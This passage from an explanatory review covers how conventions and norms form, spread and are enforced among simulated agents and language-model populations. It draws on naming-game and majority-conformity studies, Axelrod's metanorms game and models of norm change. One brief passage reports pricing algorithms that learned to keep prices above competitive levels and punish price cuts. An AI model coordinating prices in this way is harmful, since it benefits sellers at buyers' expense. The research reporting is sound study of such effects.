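In a fleet where 60 per cent keep left and a jam earns 0, left-keepers average 0.6 per meeting and right-keepers 0.4. With *s* = 10, a right-keeper that compares itself with a left-keeper switches with probability 0.88, and the reverse switch has probability 0.12. If every robot makes one comparison, the share that keeps left rises from 60 to about 78 per cent. Copying the majority would also have increased that share.

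Now suppose that the corridor's layout makes passing on the right quicker, so that a pass there earns 2. With 60 per cent on the left, left-keepers still average 0.6, but right-keepers average 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Robots that copy the successful will move to the right, which is better for everyone, while robots that copy the majority will move to the left. If 70 per cent start on the left, left-keepers average 0.7 and right-keepers only 0.6, so both rules lead the fleet to the left, the worse side. A robot that then tries the right on its own earns nothing, so learning from reward won't move the fleet to the right either. Coenen, Raafat and Chater (2011), in *Investigating Convention Shifts and Team Reasoning in Multi-Agent Simulations*, observe that societies can get stuck this way, and that classical game theory does not easily explain how rational players would choose between conventions, even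 when some give higher rewards.

Copying successful agents can also destroy a useful norm. In the corridor too narrow for passing, a robot that never backs out earns more reward on average than one that gives way. Robots that copy those with higher rewards will therefore gradually stop giving way, which leaves them all worse off. Robots that copy the majority would keep the norm if most of them gave way at the start, but they would also keep a harmful norm if most of them followed it.

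Reward and imitation may have a common origin. According to Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026), researchers have begun to explain imitation as something that agents can learn from reward.

### Language models in the naming game

The agents described so far follow an update rule that a designer wrote. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the rule with a language model and tested whether groups would still converge.

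They used the naming game, which researchers had already studied with simple programs and with people. In the classic version, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. A speaker picks a word from its list, and if the hearer has the same word, both delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list. Through these pairwise agreements, a whole population can settle on a single word.

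In the main experiment, groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters. At each step the program picked two agents at random and had each choose a letter. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five meetings, including both players' choices and its own points. The prompt instructed the agent to maximise its own score in a game between two players. It didn't mention the group, and agents got no reward for agreement across the group. The program shuffled the list of letters every time to stop agents from favouring the first one.

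Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of Meta's models, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. These models, from 2023 and 2024, are now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Groups of every model reached consensus. This took about 15 rounds, adjusted for group size, for all but Llama 2, the oldest. Several letters were about equally popular at first, and then one quickly pulled ahead. With Llama 3, the result also held in groups of up to 200 agents and when agents could choose from all 26 letters.

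### How neutral agents produced a biased group

The simulated drivers settled on left as often as right, but groups choosing letters settled on some more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their groups always settled on "A", because individual agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had any history. But even in groups whose agents had shown no initial preference, some letters became dominant more often than others.

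Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. None of the models showed a statistically significant preference when their memory was empty. Yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because M won 26 of 40 runs and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

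The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 through an agent's first three choices. On its first, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. On its second, it nearly always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched to its partner's letter if it had not. This behaviour favours neither letter. If the agents had always behaved this way, two that clashed would have swapped letters, and the number choosing M would have stayed the same.

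The difference appeared on the third choice, among agents that had failed twice. Those that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. Those with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. They would have chosen it 85 per cent of the time if the model treated the letters alike. Across all the likely histories, 56 per cent of agents chose M on the third choice. From then on, agents met M more often, matched on it more often and repeated it, so the small lead grew until everyone used M.

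An agent could therefore seem neutral when tested without a history but still respond to certain histories with a bias. This bias came from the individual model and was exposed by histories that only interaction produced. Training the model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause the bias, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training also developed one from a neutral start. A later study in *PNAS*, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), found that interaction can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn existing ones, depending on the number of agents.

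The bias also affected how firmly a group held to its letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter and gave some of the agents a fixed instruction to play the other, whatever happened. They then looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that would make the rest switch:

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
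|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. In the groups that needed committed agents, the required share ranged from 2 per cent to a majority of 67 per cent. The 2 per cent figure comes from only three runs, with agents that remembered three meetings instead of five. Even so, the range is too wide for a single critical mass to describe all four models, or even both letters within one model.

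### Agreement without reward

The agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave their agents no such incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

At the start, half the agents in a group held one opinion and half held another, represented by meaningless labels such as "k" and "z". The program repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked it to choose which one to support. Agents had no memory of earlier choices, no points to gain by agreeing, and no instruction to agree. The researchers avoided labels such as "yes" and "no" because the models strongly preferred "yes", and they swapped the labels at random to cancel out any smaller preferences.

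Researchers tested ten older models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, within an average of ten choices per agent. Agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B agents moved towards full agreement but didn't reach it in that time.

De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly agents followed the majority. They defined *m* as the first opinion's lead, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed this curve:

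P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β, called the majority force, differs between models and group sizes. The curve is the logistic copying rule with the majority's lead in place of the difference in payoffs. Physicists use the same curve to describe how atoms in a magnet align with one another.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55 per cent chance of choosing that opinion. This is less than the 60 per cent who already hold it, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the chance is 77 per cent and the majority tends to grow, with the turning point at β = 1.

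A β above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily a unanimous one. When nearly all agents agree, each new choice still goes the other way with a probability of about e^(−2β). With β = 1.5, a group of 50 would have two or three dissenters at any time. With β = 3, it would usually have none. Larger groups need a larger β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. For most models, however, β fell as the group grew. Each of those models therefore had a size beyond which consensus became very unlikely:

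| Model | Largest group likely to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | At least 1,000, the largest size tested |

The result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents is less certain than the others because the researchers timed only one run at that size. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 personal relationships. But ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only read a list of choices.

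The limit may come from how the agents read that list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents followed a strong majority at every group size, but became worse at following a slight one as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues found no similar decline when they gave models simple counting tasks, so the difficulty probably isn't just counting.

These agents' agreement is a dominant norm in the sense of a common behaviour. It isn't a convention, because they gained nothing by following the majority, unlike agents that share a corridor. It isn't a social norm either, because none of these agents reacted to dissent. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expects adding goals or rewards would make coordination easier.

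Models in a mixed group don't all have equal influence. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), twelve agents ran a larger model and twelve ran a smaller one from the same family, and each set started with a different label. In the families whose model sizes are public, the larger model's label came out ahead. Its agents moved some way towards the other label early on, but the smaller model's agents moved most of the way towards theirs. When the models were similar in size but from different families, neither had such a clear advantage.

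### When the majority is wrong

It makes no difference which of two meaningless labels wins, but the outcome did matter in two follow-up studies that Dolan describes, both by members of De Marzo's team. In one, the researchers adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because the rest of the group had given it. The models always answered correctly on their own, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt said that others had done so. They conformed more often when the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

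The other follow-up used 100 pairs of opposing opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents often settled for long periods on a position that most would have rejected on their own. A chance majority early in the run was enough to start this, and each agent that joined the majority made it more persuasive to the next. A few agents programmed never to change their minds could also push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents.

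ScienceAlert gives the example of programming agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. The agents might find a better function by measuring how fast each one runs, but if they take popularity as a sign of quality, every new use of the inefficient function gives them another reason to use it.

### Whether the models were repeating their training data

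Language models learn from large amounts of text, which may include research on conventions. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that this undermines the naming-game results. The agents may have recognised the game and reproduced the outcome predicted in the literature. An experimenter who sees only their choices could not tell whether they had done this or had formed a convention spontaneously.

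To test the idea, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the last word that matched, which makes it unsurprising that agents choose that word again.

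In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the naming game. They say the puzzle was how pairs that have agreed on different words end up with the same one, not how two agents come to agree. The rule also treats all words alike, so it can't explain why some words won more often than others.

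To address the concern about data leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they thought they were playing against one partner or a whole population. The models always answered that they had one partner. A player who believes this should keep using the first word that works, as GPT-4.1 had recommended to Barrie and Törnberg. But if all the agents did that, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would never agree. Since the groups did agree, the agents must have been responding to the partners they met. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that if the agents had been following a memorised script, they would not have given in to a committed minority, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents would not have dropped Q of their own accord.

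The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were reproducing an outcome they had read about. The literature may still have influenced their local behaviour, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might know from its training that repeating a success is sensible. That knowledge alone would not have produced the outcome, because agents that only repeated successes and switched after failures would have kept swapping letters. The outcome depended on how the agents handled mixed histories of success and failure, which neither side asked the models about.

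Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, but doubt that researchers could easily invent one that also reveals something about human behaviour. They note a similar problem with human players, because economics students, who have studied coordination games, are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium.

The objection applies differently to De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, whose prompt described no payoffs and so gave the agents no coordination game to recognise. The agents may still have learned to side with the majority from human writing, in which people often do so.

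## How punishment keeps norms in place

A norm about which side to pass on needs no enforcement, because a robot that switches sides gets jammed and is worse off. The rule that an empty robot backs out of a corridor too narrow for passing is harder to maintain. A robot that refuses avoids a loss of 1 each time, however many of the others obey, so learning from reward and copying successful robots both weaken the rule. It can last only if refusing makes the robot lose more than 1 on average, for example because the others stop giving way to it. But penalising a robot takes time and effort, which each robot can avoid by leaving the job to others.

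Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), Galán and Izquierdo rebuilt his simulation from the published description and ran it for far longer than Axelrod's computers allowed.

### Axelrod's norms game

Twenty agents play in rounds, and in each round every agent gets one chance to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, so the group's total score falls by 16. An agent that doesn't defect changes nobody's score.

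Each chance to defect has a known probability, S, that any given agent will see the defection. The program draws a new value of S between 0 and 1 for each chance. An agent that sees a defection may punish the defector, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. The agent defects whenever its boldness is greater than S, the chance of being seen, so an agent with a boldness of 3/7 defects if that chance is below about 43 per cent. Its vengefulness, V, is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Both numbers start at random and can take eight values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7.

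A generation lasts four rounds. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average then leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program adds or removes agents at random to keep the number at 20, and it flips about 1 per cent of the bits that encode the strategies. Strategies that score well become more common, although no agent learns during its life.

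The average penalty for a defection is the number of onlookers, times the chance that each one sees it, times the chance that each punishes, times the loss:

average penalty = 19 × S × V × 9 = 171SV

If S is one half, this is 85.5V, which cancels the gain of 3 when V is about 0.035. The agents could therefore ignore more than 96 per cent of the defections they saw and defecting would still bring no net gain. The threshold rises to about 0.047 once competition between agents is included, because a defection also lowers every rival's score by 1, and punishing it lowers the punisher's own score.

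A low level of vengefulness deters defection only when defections are easy to see. If S is 0.05, vengefulness must reach 35 per cent to cancel the 3-point gain from defecting. If S is 0.01, the defector loses only 1.71 of those points even if everyone punishes every defection they see.

### Why vengefulness erodes

If every agent has a boldness of one half, each defects at half its opportunities, when the chance of being seen is below one half. That chance averages one quarter across those defections, so an agent can expect to see 19 × ½ × ¼, or about 2.4, defections per round and 9.5 per generation. Punishing them all lowers its own score by 19. It lowers the other agents' scores by 85.5 in total, but that is only 4.5 each, so the punisher ends up well behind the agents it has punished. It ends up even further behind an agent that punishes nobody, which gets the same benefit from deterrence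 without the loss from punishing.

Punishing is worthwhile for an agent while offenders are rare, because punishing one rival lowers the agent's own score by 2 and the rival's by 9. But an agent that punishes five different offenders loses 10 in total, more than the 9 that each of them loses from its punishment.

Vengeful agents therefore leave fewer copies. Once vengefulness is low enough, the boldest agents score highest, and the norm collapses. The same problem arises outside this game. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that anyone who punishes others at a loss to themselves provides a public good, which people who cooperate but don't punish can exploit.

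Axelrod ran the simulation only five times, for 100 generations each, and got three quite different outcomes. He still concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galán and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that he was right. In a simplified mathematical version of the game, the only stable state has every agent fully bold and none vengeful.

### Punishing those who don't punish

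Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which letting an offence pass is itself an offence. When an agent sees a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same probability S of noticing. Those that notice may punish the bystander, again at a cost of 2 to themselves and 9 to their target. With everyone's vengefulness at V, ignoring the defection costs the bystander an average of

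18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV

while punishing the defector would have cost 2. If S is one half, ignoring it becomes the more expensive choice as soon as V exceeds about 2.5 per cent.

This seems only to repeat the problem, since whoever punishes the bystanders also takes a loss. Axelrod's model avoids an endless regress by using one number, vengefulness, for both kinds of punishment, so an agent can't be strict with defectors and lenient with bystanders. Axelrod assumes this link, and his simulation doesn't show how it would arise.

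Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations. The norm became established in all five, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

### A million generations later

In Galán and Izquierdo's 1,000 runs, the norm was almost always in place at 100 generations, which matched Axelrod's results. After a million generations, it had usually collapsed. Starting conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can move the population from any combination of strategies to any other.

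The norm fails because it deters defection so well that agents do better by not punishing the few defections that remain. In the simplified version, a society where everyone punishes settles at a boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024. The 4 is a defector's gain of 3 plus the 1 that each rival loses, and the 169 is the 171 from the penalty sum less the 2 that each rival loses by punishing. Agents then defect only when onlookers have less than a 2.4 per cent chance of seeing them. But a bystander who ignores such a defection is just as unlikely to be noticed. At S = 0.01, a bystander loses 1.62 on average by ignoring a defection and 2 by punishing it, so lenient agents begin to do better. As they spread, bystanders face less punishment and can safely ignore more visible defections too, so boldness rises again.

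In the full simulation, defections often stop altogether for a while. Vengefulness then has no effect on anyone's score, so it drifts at random. When somebody next defects, there may be too few punishers left to stop defection from spreading.

Small changes to the model altered the outcome in both directions:

| Change to Axelrod's settings | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1 to 0.1 per cent | Collapsed much sooner, and rarely recovered |
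| Punishing bystanders made ten times milder and ten times cheaper | Collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapsed quickly and almost for good |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |

Galán and Izquierdo consider the milder punishment more realistic than the original. In Axelrod's version, an agent can gain at most 3 in a round by defecting, but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. People may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but they rarely grumble at colleagues who didn't complain about it.

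In the last row of the table, a greater temptation to defect made the norm safer. With a gain of 10, boldness settles at 11/169, or about 0.065, so some defections remain visible enough to test whether bystanders punish them. At S = 0.05, an agent loses 8.1 by ignoring a defection, four times what it loses by punishing it. Frequent temptation to break the norm therefore keeps agents enforcing it. Galán and Izquierdo doubt that this would work if agents could punish defectors without also punishing bystanders, though the norm has survived in other simulations that separate the two tendencies.

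Axelrod's conclusion holds only in a weaker form, that metanorms can delay a collapse, perhaps for a long time. A generation has no fixed length in the model, so 100 generations might cover the whole life of some real societies. But whether metanorms prevent collapse depends on details that no theory of norms determines, such as the rule for choosing parents.

Whether punishment sustains a norm also depends on who can see whom. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on networks where a defection harms everyone but only the defector's direct contacts can see and punish it. An agent can punish another for ignoring a defection only if it is linked to both that agent and the defector, so metanorms need triangles of mutual contacts. In a simplified mathematical version, adding triangles while keeping the number of links the same made a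 stable norm more likely. Adding links without adding triangles made it less likely, presumably because each extra contact adds a potential defector to punish without adding a witness to any failure to punish.

### Almost any behaviour will do

Punishment can sustain a useless rule as well as a useful one, because an agent does better to obey any rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the reward lost by obeying. For example, a fleet of 20 robots might penalise any member that enters the lift without first circling the lobby. Circling reduces a robot's reward by 2. Each of the other 19 robots has a 50% chance of seeing an offence and a 10% chance of punishing an offence it sees, and each punishment is a penalty of 9. The expected penalty is 19 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 9 = 8.55, so every robot does better to circle. If the robots also punish those that let offenders off, they have a reason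 to keep punishing, even though the whole fleet would gain by dropping the rule.

According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson proved in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. Which behaviour it stabilises depends on accidents of history, so different groups end up enforcing different customs. The agents that learned from public sanctions to plant blue berries, which none of them preferred, are a small example.

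Pricing software offers a more worrying example. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices because their coordination depended on earlier events in the run. Punishment sustained this norm as well as it would have sustained a useful one, even though the norm benefited sellers at buyers' expense.

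The fact that agents reliably punish violations of a norm is not evidence that the norm is worth having. Punishment also can't keep every norm in place. A rule will fail if agents lose more by obeying it than they would from the average penalty for breaking it, or if no agent will give something up to enforce it.

### Whether pointless rules help

Human societies have many rules about dress, gestures and food that people can break without directly harming anyone. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these silly rules, without implying that the people who follow them find them silly. They contrast them with important rules, such as speed limits, which directly benefit others when followed. For example, among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, keep them warm in smoke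 and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who made extra-long arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what a group might gain from silly rules, which have no direct stakes. In their model, each of 100 agents decides whether to stay in a group or leave it for good. When an important rule is at stake, an agent gains 1 if the bystander is the kind that punishes violations and loses 1 if not. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Agents don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. They also learn whether a bystander is a punisher from encounters governed by silly rules. However, punishers lose a small amount in every encounter by signaling that they would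 punish.

When 60 per cent of members were punishers and members were already fairly sure of it, silly rules only did harm. Signalling reduced agents' payoffs, and groups with more silly rules shrank and collapsed more often. The rules became useful when a shock made members less confident. Agents in a settled group began with beliefs equivalent to having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so meeting one more non-punisher lowered their estimate of the share of punishers only from 60 to 59 per cent. After the shock, their beliefs carried the weight of just two meetings, so a single non-punisher lowered the estimate to 40 per cent, and membership no longer looked worthwhile. Silly rules let agents gather more evidence about how many members were punishers before they met many situations with something at stake. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly and there were nine silly encounters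 for every important one, about 75 per cent of the shaken groups survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members.

In another test, the share of punishers really did fall to 40 per cent, so members lost by staying. Groups with many silly rules then broke up sooner, which was better for their members. The silly rules thus helped agents tell a false alarm from a real fall in the share of punishers. They did not make anyone more willing to punish, because each agent's type was fixed from the start.

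In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to learn how to punish. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and ate coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to earn only 1 point for each berry it ate. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, which made it hard to learn which colour had caused the drop.

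Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the agent it hit. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. Hitting an agent marked in this way earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15. This gave agents an immediate reason to avoid the berry. A berry is worth 4 points and an agent that is hit loses 35, so eating the poisonous berry loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above about 11 per cent. Other groups had the same taboo and an identical one on a harmless berry.

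Groups with the useful taboo did better than groups with no rules, and groups that also had the pointless taboo did better still. Köster and colleagues attribute the further gain to the extra practice at enforcement that the pointless taboo gives agents. Agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but they spot a marked agent, chase it and aim the beam in the same way whichever berry it ate. Better enforcement then makes it easier for agents to learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

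Their 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, shows the order in which the skills developed. Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked targets, because each such hit lost points for both sides. They then got better at hitting marked targets, and finally they ate fewer forbidden berries. Groups without any taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Some groups with only the useful taboo later relapsed into hitting agents indiscriminately, while groups with both taboos did not.

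In the preprint, agents with the extra taboo consistently spent less time poisoned, but their groups earned more only in the middle of training. The group still loses 20 points with every justified punishment, and the pointless rule adds little once the agents have learned to enforce the useful one. The benefit tended to be larger when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, though it didn't rise steadily.

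The experimenters rewarded these agents for punishing, so the agents never faced the problem that Axelrod's agents failed to overcome. The 15-point bonus stands for whatever makes punishing rewarding in a real society, and the agents only had to learn how to earn it. The experiment is evidence about how agents learn to enforce norms, but it doesn't explain why they would do so if punishing left them worse off.

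### Language models that punish

Two experiments from 2024 tested language-model agents on similar problems. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites them as reporting that language models can enforce metanorms and evolve cooperative norms. Both used models that are now several generations old, so they are best read as early history.

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami adapted Axelrod's metanorms game for agents that talked to one another in ordinary language. Through conversation, the agents came to punish those who had failed to punish cheating, although they had no fixed vengefulness score that made them do so. Such enforcement would be harder to sustain if offenders hit back. If a punisher in Axelrod's game had a one-in-ten chance of losing another 9 points to retaliation, the average loss from punishing would rise from 2 points to 2.9.

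Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game, in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone does best if everyone is generous, but each donor keeps more by giving nothing. At the end of each generation, the more successful agents survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with more resources than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash, and those did better than groups running GPT-4o. When donors could also punish another agent by spending resources to reduce that agent's, the Claude groups did better still but the other two did not, so the benefit of punishment depended on how each model used it.

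More recently, researchers have also tried using a dedicated judge, such as the separate model that judged the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. The agents then don't need to watch one another, but the society depends on the judge's accuracy.

### Hints and messages

People often enforce norms with a cold look or a quiet word before they impose a penalty. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, built such signals into a system called Nest and tested it in a simulated pandemic. A hundred agents, 30 of them infected at the start, moved between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm was that infected agents should stay out of public places, and the penalty for breaking it was forced quarantine.

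In one version of the society, healthy agents could only impose the penalty. In others, they could also express an emotion, send a message explaining that the behaviour leads to quarantine, or give a hint of disapproval that the offender had to interpret. Agents treated messages and hints as possible penalties, giving a message 50 per cent of the weight of a real penalty and a hint 30 per cent. Any agent in the same place could see the exchange and learn from it. Tzeng and colleagues adjusted how often each signal occurred so that no society received more information than another.

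Societies with hints established norms faster, and their agents incurred fewer penalties and were more satisfied. An agent that hears a warning can change its behaviour before it loses days to quarantine, and bystanders learn from the warning without having broken the norm themselves.

Hints might also reduce what enforcers lose. Suppose that, in Axelrod's game, a hint lowered its sender's score by 0.1 and felt to its target like a loss of 2.7, or 30 per cent of a punishment. An agent could then hint at all 19 others in a round and lose 1.9, less than the loss each target felt. An agent that used real punishments had lost more than any one target after its fifth. Nest doesn't test this, because its agents lose nothing when they hint or penalise.

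The simulation also makes hints unusually effective. All signals are honest and agents know how to read them, although they sometimes misjudge who is ill. A healthy agent looks sick to others 20 per cent of the time, so some of the disapproval falls on agents that have done nothing wrong. The designers chose the weight of 30 per cent, and every society that used hints also used quarantine as a penalty. If quarantine never followed the hints, agents that learn from experience might reasonably start to ignore them.

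A message can also make a penalty more effective by explaining what it is for. A fine on its own can look like a price or a personal attack, but a message tells the offender, and anyone watching, which rule was broken. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and both together in a game where players choose whether to contribute to a common fund. Punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm. The researchers then simulated the game with agents whose willingness to contribute depended on their own gain and on how salient the norm was to them, to test whether these two factors could explain how the human players had behaved.

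## Why norms shift when beliefs or goals change

Punishment and messages can hold a norm in place, but the reasons for following it may change in the meantime. Return to the corridor where two robots can pass if they keep to the same side. Every robot keeps left, and then builders fit new doors that make passing on the right quicker. Let *a* be the value to a robot of a clean pass on the left and *b* the value of one on the right, and score a jam as 0. A robot that believes a share *q* of the robots it meets keep right can expect to earn *q* × *b* by keeping right and (1 − *q*) × *a* by keeping left. It does better to switch when

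q·b > (1 − q)·a, which is the same as q > a/(a + b)

The robot's switching threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A change in goals, or in how well each side serves them, alters *a* and *b* and so moves the threshold. A change in beliefs about the other robots changes *q*.

If both sides are worth 1, the threshold is one half. If the new doors raise *b* to 4, the threshold falls to one fifth, and a robot that expects a quarter of the others to keep right will now join them. But in a fleet where every robot keeps left and expects the rest to do so, *q* is 0, which is below any positive threshold, so no rise in *b* gives a robot a reason to switch first. A robot that switched alone would earn 0 instead of 1, although every robot would earn 4 if they all switched together.

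A society can therefore keep following a norm long after its members' goals have changed. If something lifts *q* above the threshold, the norm may change suddenly, because each robot that switches raises *q* for the others.

Random trials can push a robot's estimate of *q* above the threshold. Suppose each robot picks a side at random in a tenth of its meetings, so that 5 per cent of all moves are to the right, and estimates *q* from its last five partners. With a threshold of one half, it switches only if at least three of the five kept right, which has a chance of about 0.12 per cent. With a threshold of one fifth, two are enough, and the chance rises to about 2.3 per cent. The new doors therefore make a chance switch nearly 20 times as likely, even though the true share of moves to the right is still far below the threshold. The length of the lag depends on how soon enough robots happen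 to switch at about the same time.

A better convention is harder and slower to adopt when failing to coordinate does more damage. If each robot loses *f* in a jam, the share of robots that must use the new convention before others gain by switching is (a + f)/(a + b + 2f), where *a* and *b* are the payoffs from coordinating on the old and new conventions. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 4, this threshold is 0.2 when *f* is 0 and 0.4 when *f* is 5, and it approaches one half as *f* grows.

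### How quickly societies follow their goals

De, Nau and Gelfand modelled this last point in *Understanding Norm Change* (2017). Their agents choose between an old norm worth *a* and a new one worth *b*, and a number *c* between 0 and 1 represents the society's need for coordination. Two agents that choose the same norm each earn its full value, while two that choose different norms each earn 1 − *c* times the value of their own choice. If *c* is 1, a mismatch earns nothing and the switching threshold is a/(a + b), as in the corridor. If *c* is 0, other agents' choices don't affect an agent's payoff.

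When everyone follows the old norm, an agent that stays with it earns *a* and one that switches alone earns (1 − *c*)*b*. An agent therefore gains by switching alone whenever *c* is below (*b* − *a*)/*b*, so the old norm can't last. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, that limit is 0.75. When *c* is above the limit, the new norm can take over only if a large enough share of agents already follow it. Under the model's formula, this share is 5 per cent when *c* is 0.8, 13 per cent when it is 0.9, and 20 per cent when it is 1.

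De and colleagues take their interpretation from cultural psychology, which calls societies with strict norms tight and those with permissive norms loose. Researchers have linked tightness to threats such as natural disasters and invasions, which people survive by coordinating. In the model, a tight society has a high *c*. A loose society adopts a new norm that is only slightly better, but a tight one may not. Both adopt a new norm if it is much better, though the tight society starts so slowly that it finishes later. With *c* values of 1 and 4, the tighter society changes faster than the looser one only after 80 per cent of its members have switched.

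Those results apply to an infinite population in which anyone can meet anyone. De and colleagues also simulated 2,500 agents on a grid, each of which played with its four neighbours and copied them using the logistic rule described earlier. One norm was worth 1.15 and the other 1, and at step 2,500 the two values swapped. Over 100 runs for each setting, societies with a greater need for coordination took longer to switch to the newly better norm, and those with a high enough need did not switch at all.

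The three values of *c* in these runs were 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With payoffs this close, the old norm can resist a few deviants whenever *c* is above 0.13, according to the formula for a freely mixing population. Something else must therefore have helped the societies that changed, probably agents' occasional random choices, which on a grid can produce a small cluster of matching neighbours.

In a further experiment, agents copied their neighbours' rate of making random choices, from 0 to 50 per cent, along with their norm. The payoffs swapped every 75 steps. Where the need for coordination was high, most agents ended up with low rates. Change is therefore harder in a tight society because the threshold is higher and there are fewer experimenters to reach it.

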